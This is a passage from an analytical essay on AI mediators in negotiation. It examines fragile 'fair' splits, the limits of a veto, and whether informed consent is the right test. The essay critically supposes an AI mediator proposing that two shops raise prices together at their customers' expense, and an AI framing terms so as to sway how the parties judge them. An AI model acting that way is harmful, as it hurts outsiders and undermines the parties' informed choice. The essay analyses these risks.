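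The halfway price is also risky for her. She gains only 2 points, so a small error in the AI's estimate can turn the deal into a loss for her, even though an equal split of points may look like the fairest proposal. If payment is really worth 37 points to her instead of 40, and delivery 19 instead of 16, the new deal gives her 65 points and the existing one 66.

A proposal can also benefit both parties but harm other people. Suppose two shops each sell 500 units a month at $10, and each unit costs them $8. An AI mediator proposes that both charge $12 to increase their profits. If each then sells 400 units, their combined monthly profit rises from $2,000 to $3,200. The remaining customers pay $1,600 more in total, and those who stop buying lose about $200 of benefit, if their valuations are spread evenly between the two prices. Customers therefore lose about $1,800 a month, which is more than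 the $1,200 the shops gain. The deal is still a Pareto improvement for the two shops, so a researcher who scored only their outcomes would count it as a success.

An agreement can harm outsiders even when no one conspires. In the jersey dispute, the obvious trade is a refund in return for taking down a bad review. If the review is accurate, other shoppers lose a warning about the seller. The points don't count that loss because they cover only the buyer and seller.

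### What a veto protects against

A veto lets each party refuse a proposal they recognise as bad for them, so a mediator can't impose the deal with the highest total. In the last table, a seller who knew her own priorities would reject the buyer's price and keep her 66 points.

A veto is much less useful against mistakes that the parties don't notice. As a rough illustration, suppose one AI proposal in five is bad for both sides, and each party accepts 76 per cent of good proposals and 52 per cent of bad ones, the rates at which Zheng and colleagues' participants accepted sound and faulty plans after answering questions. If the two parties judge independently, both will accept 58 per cent of the good proposals and 27 per cent of the bad ones. Bad proposals would then make up about 10 per cent of accepted deals, compared with 20 per cent of all proposals.

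If each bad proposal hurts only one side, and the other side responds as it would to a sound one, the share rises to about 15 per cent. Negotiators with money at stake may be more careful than those participants, but two people who trust the same AI may also make the same mistake.

A veto also doesn't correct a bad starting point. Suppose the seller has another customer whose offer is worth 60 points to her, but she agrees to the even split, worth 50, because she wants to be finished. If the AI then finds a deal worth 56 to each side, she is right to prefer it to the split, but she would have done better to sell to the other customer. A veto doesn't protect the two shops' customers either, because they don't have one.

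### Is informed consent the right test?

One objection to scoring agreements is that the list of issues and the weights behind a score may be incomplete. The seller might accept 44 points because she likes the buyer or wants the argument to end, and an outsider has no obvious right to dismiss those reasons. Her priorities may also have changed since she stated them. Hale and Gratch note that mediation depends on self-determination, meaning the parties decide and the mediator does not impose a solution. If the seller understands what she is giving up and still agrees, her choice may be better evidence of what she wants than a score based on her earlier answers.

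Requiring people to be informed also rules out many of the examples. If two people saw that the reversed trade made each of them give up the issue they cared about most, they would have no reason to accept it, unless something mattered to them that the points don't reflect.

This is a strong argument for leaving the decision to the parties, but not everyone who clicks "accept" has given informed consent. Zheng and colleagues' participants had the requirements in front of them and still accepted many plans that violated at least one. A researcher who wants to rely on consent has to measure whether people understood the proposal as well as count how many accepted it.

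The experiments on agreement and impasse are harder to explain this way, because participants could see exactly what each option paid. Pinkley interprets the results as people valuing agreement for its own sake, so taking $35 instead of $40 may have been a real preference. But that preference depended partly on how the researchers labeled the options. An AI drafting a proposal can likewise describe the same terms as "a fair agreement" or as "a change that costs you your payment terms".

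Consent is therefore a poor test of whether the AI found the parties any value, though it is a good test of whether the AI respected their right to decide. Before the vote, the AI could ask each party what they would give up under the new deal and whether they would make that exchange if the other side had proposed it. A seller might then realize, while she can still refuse, that she is giving up her payment terms for a delivery date she doesn't much care about.
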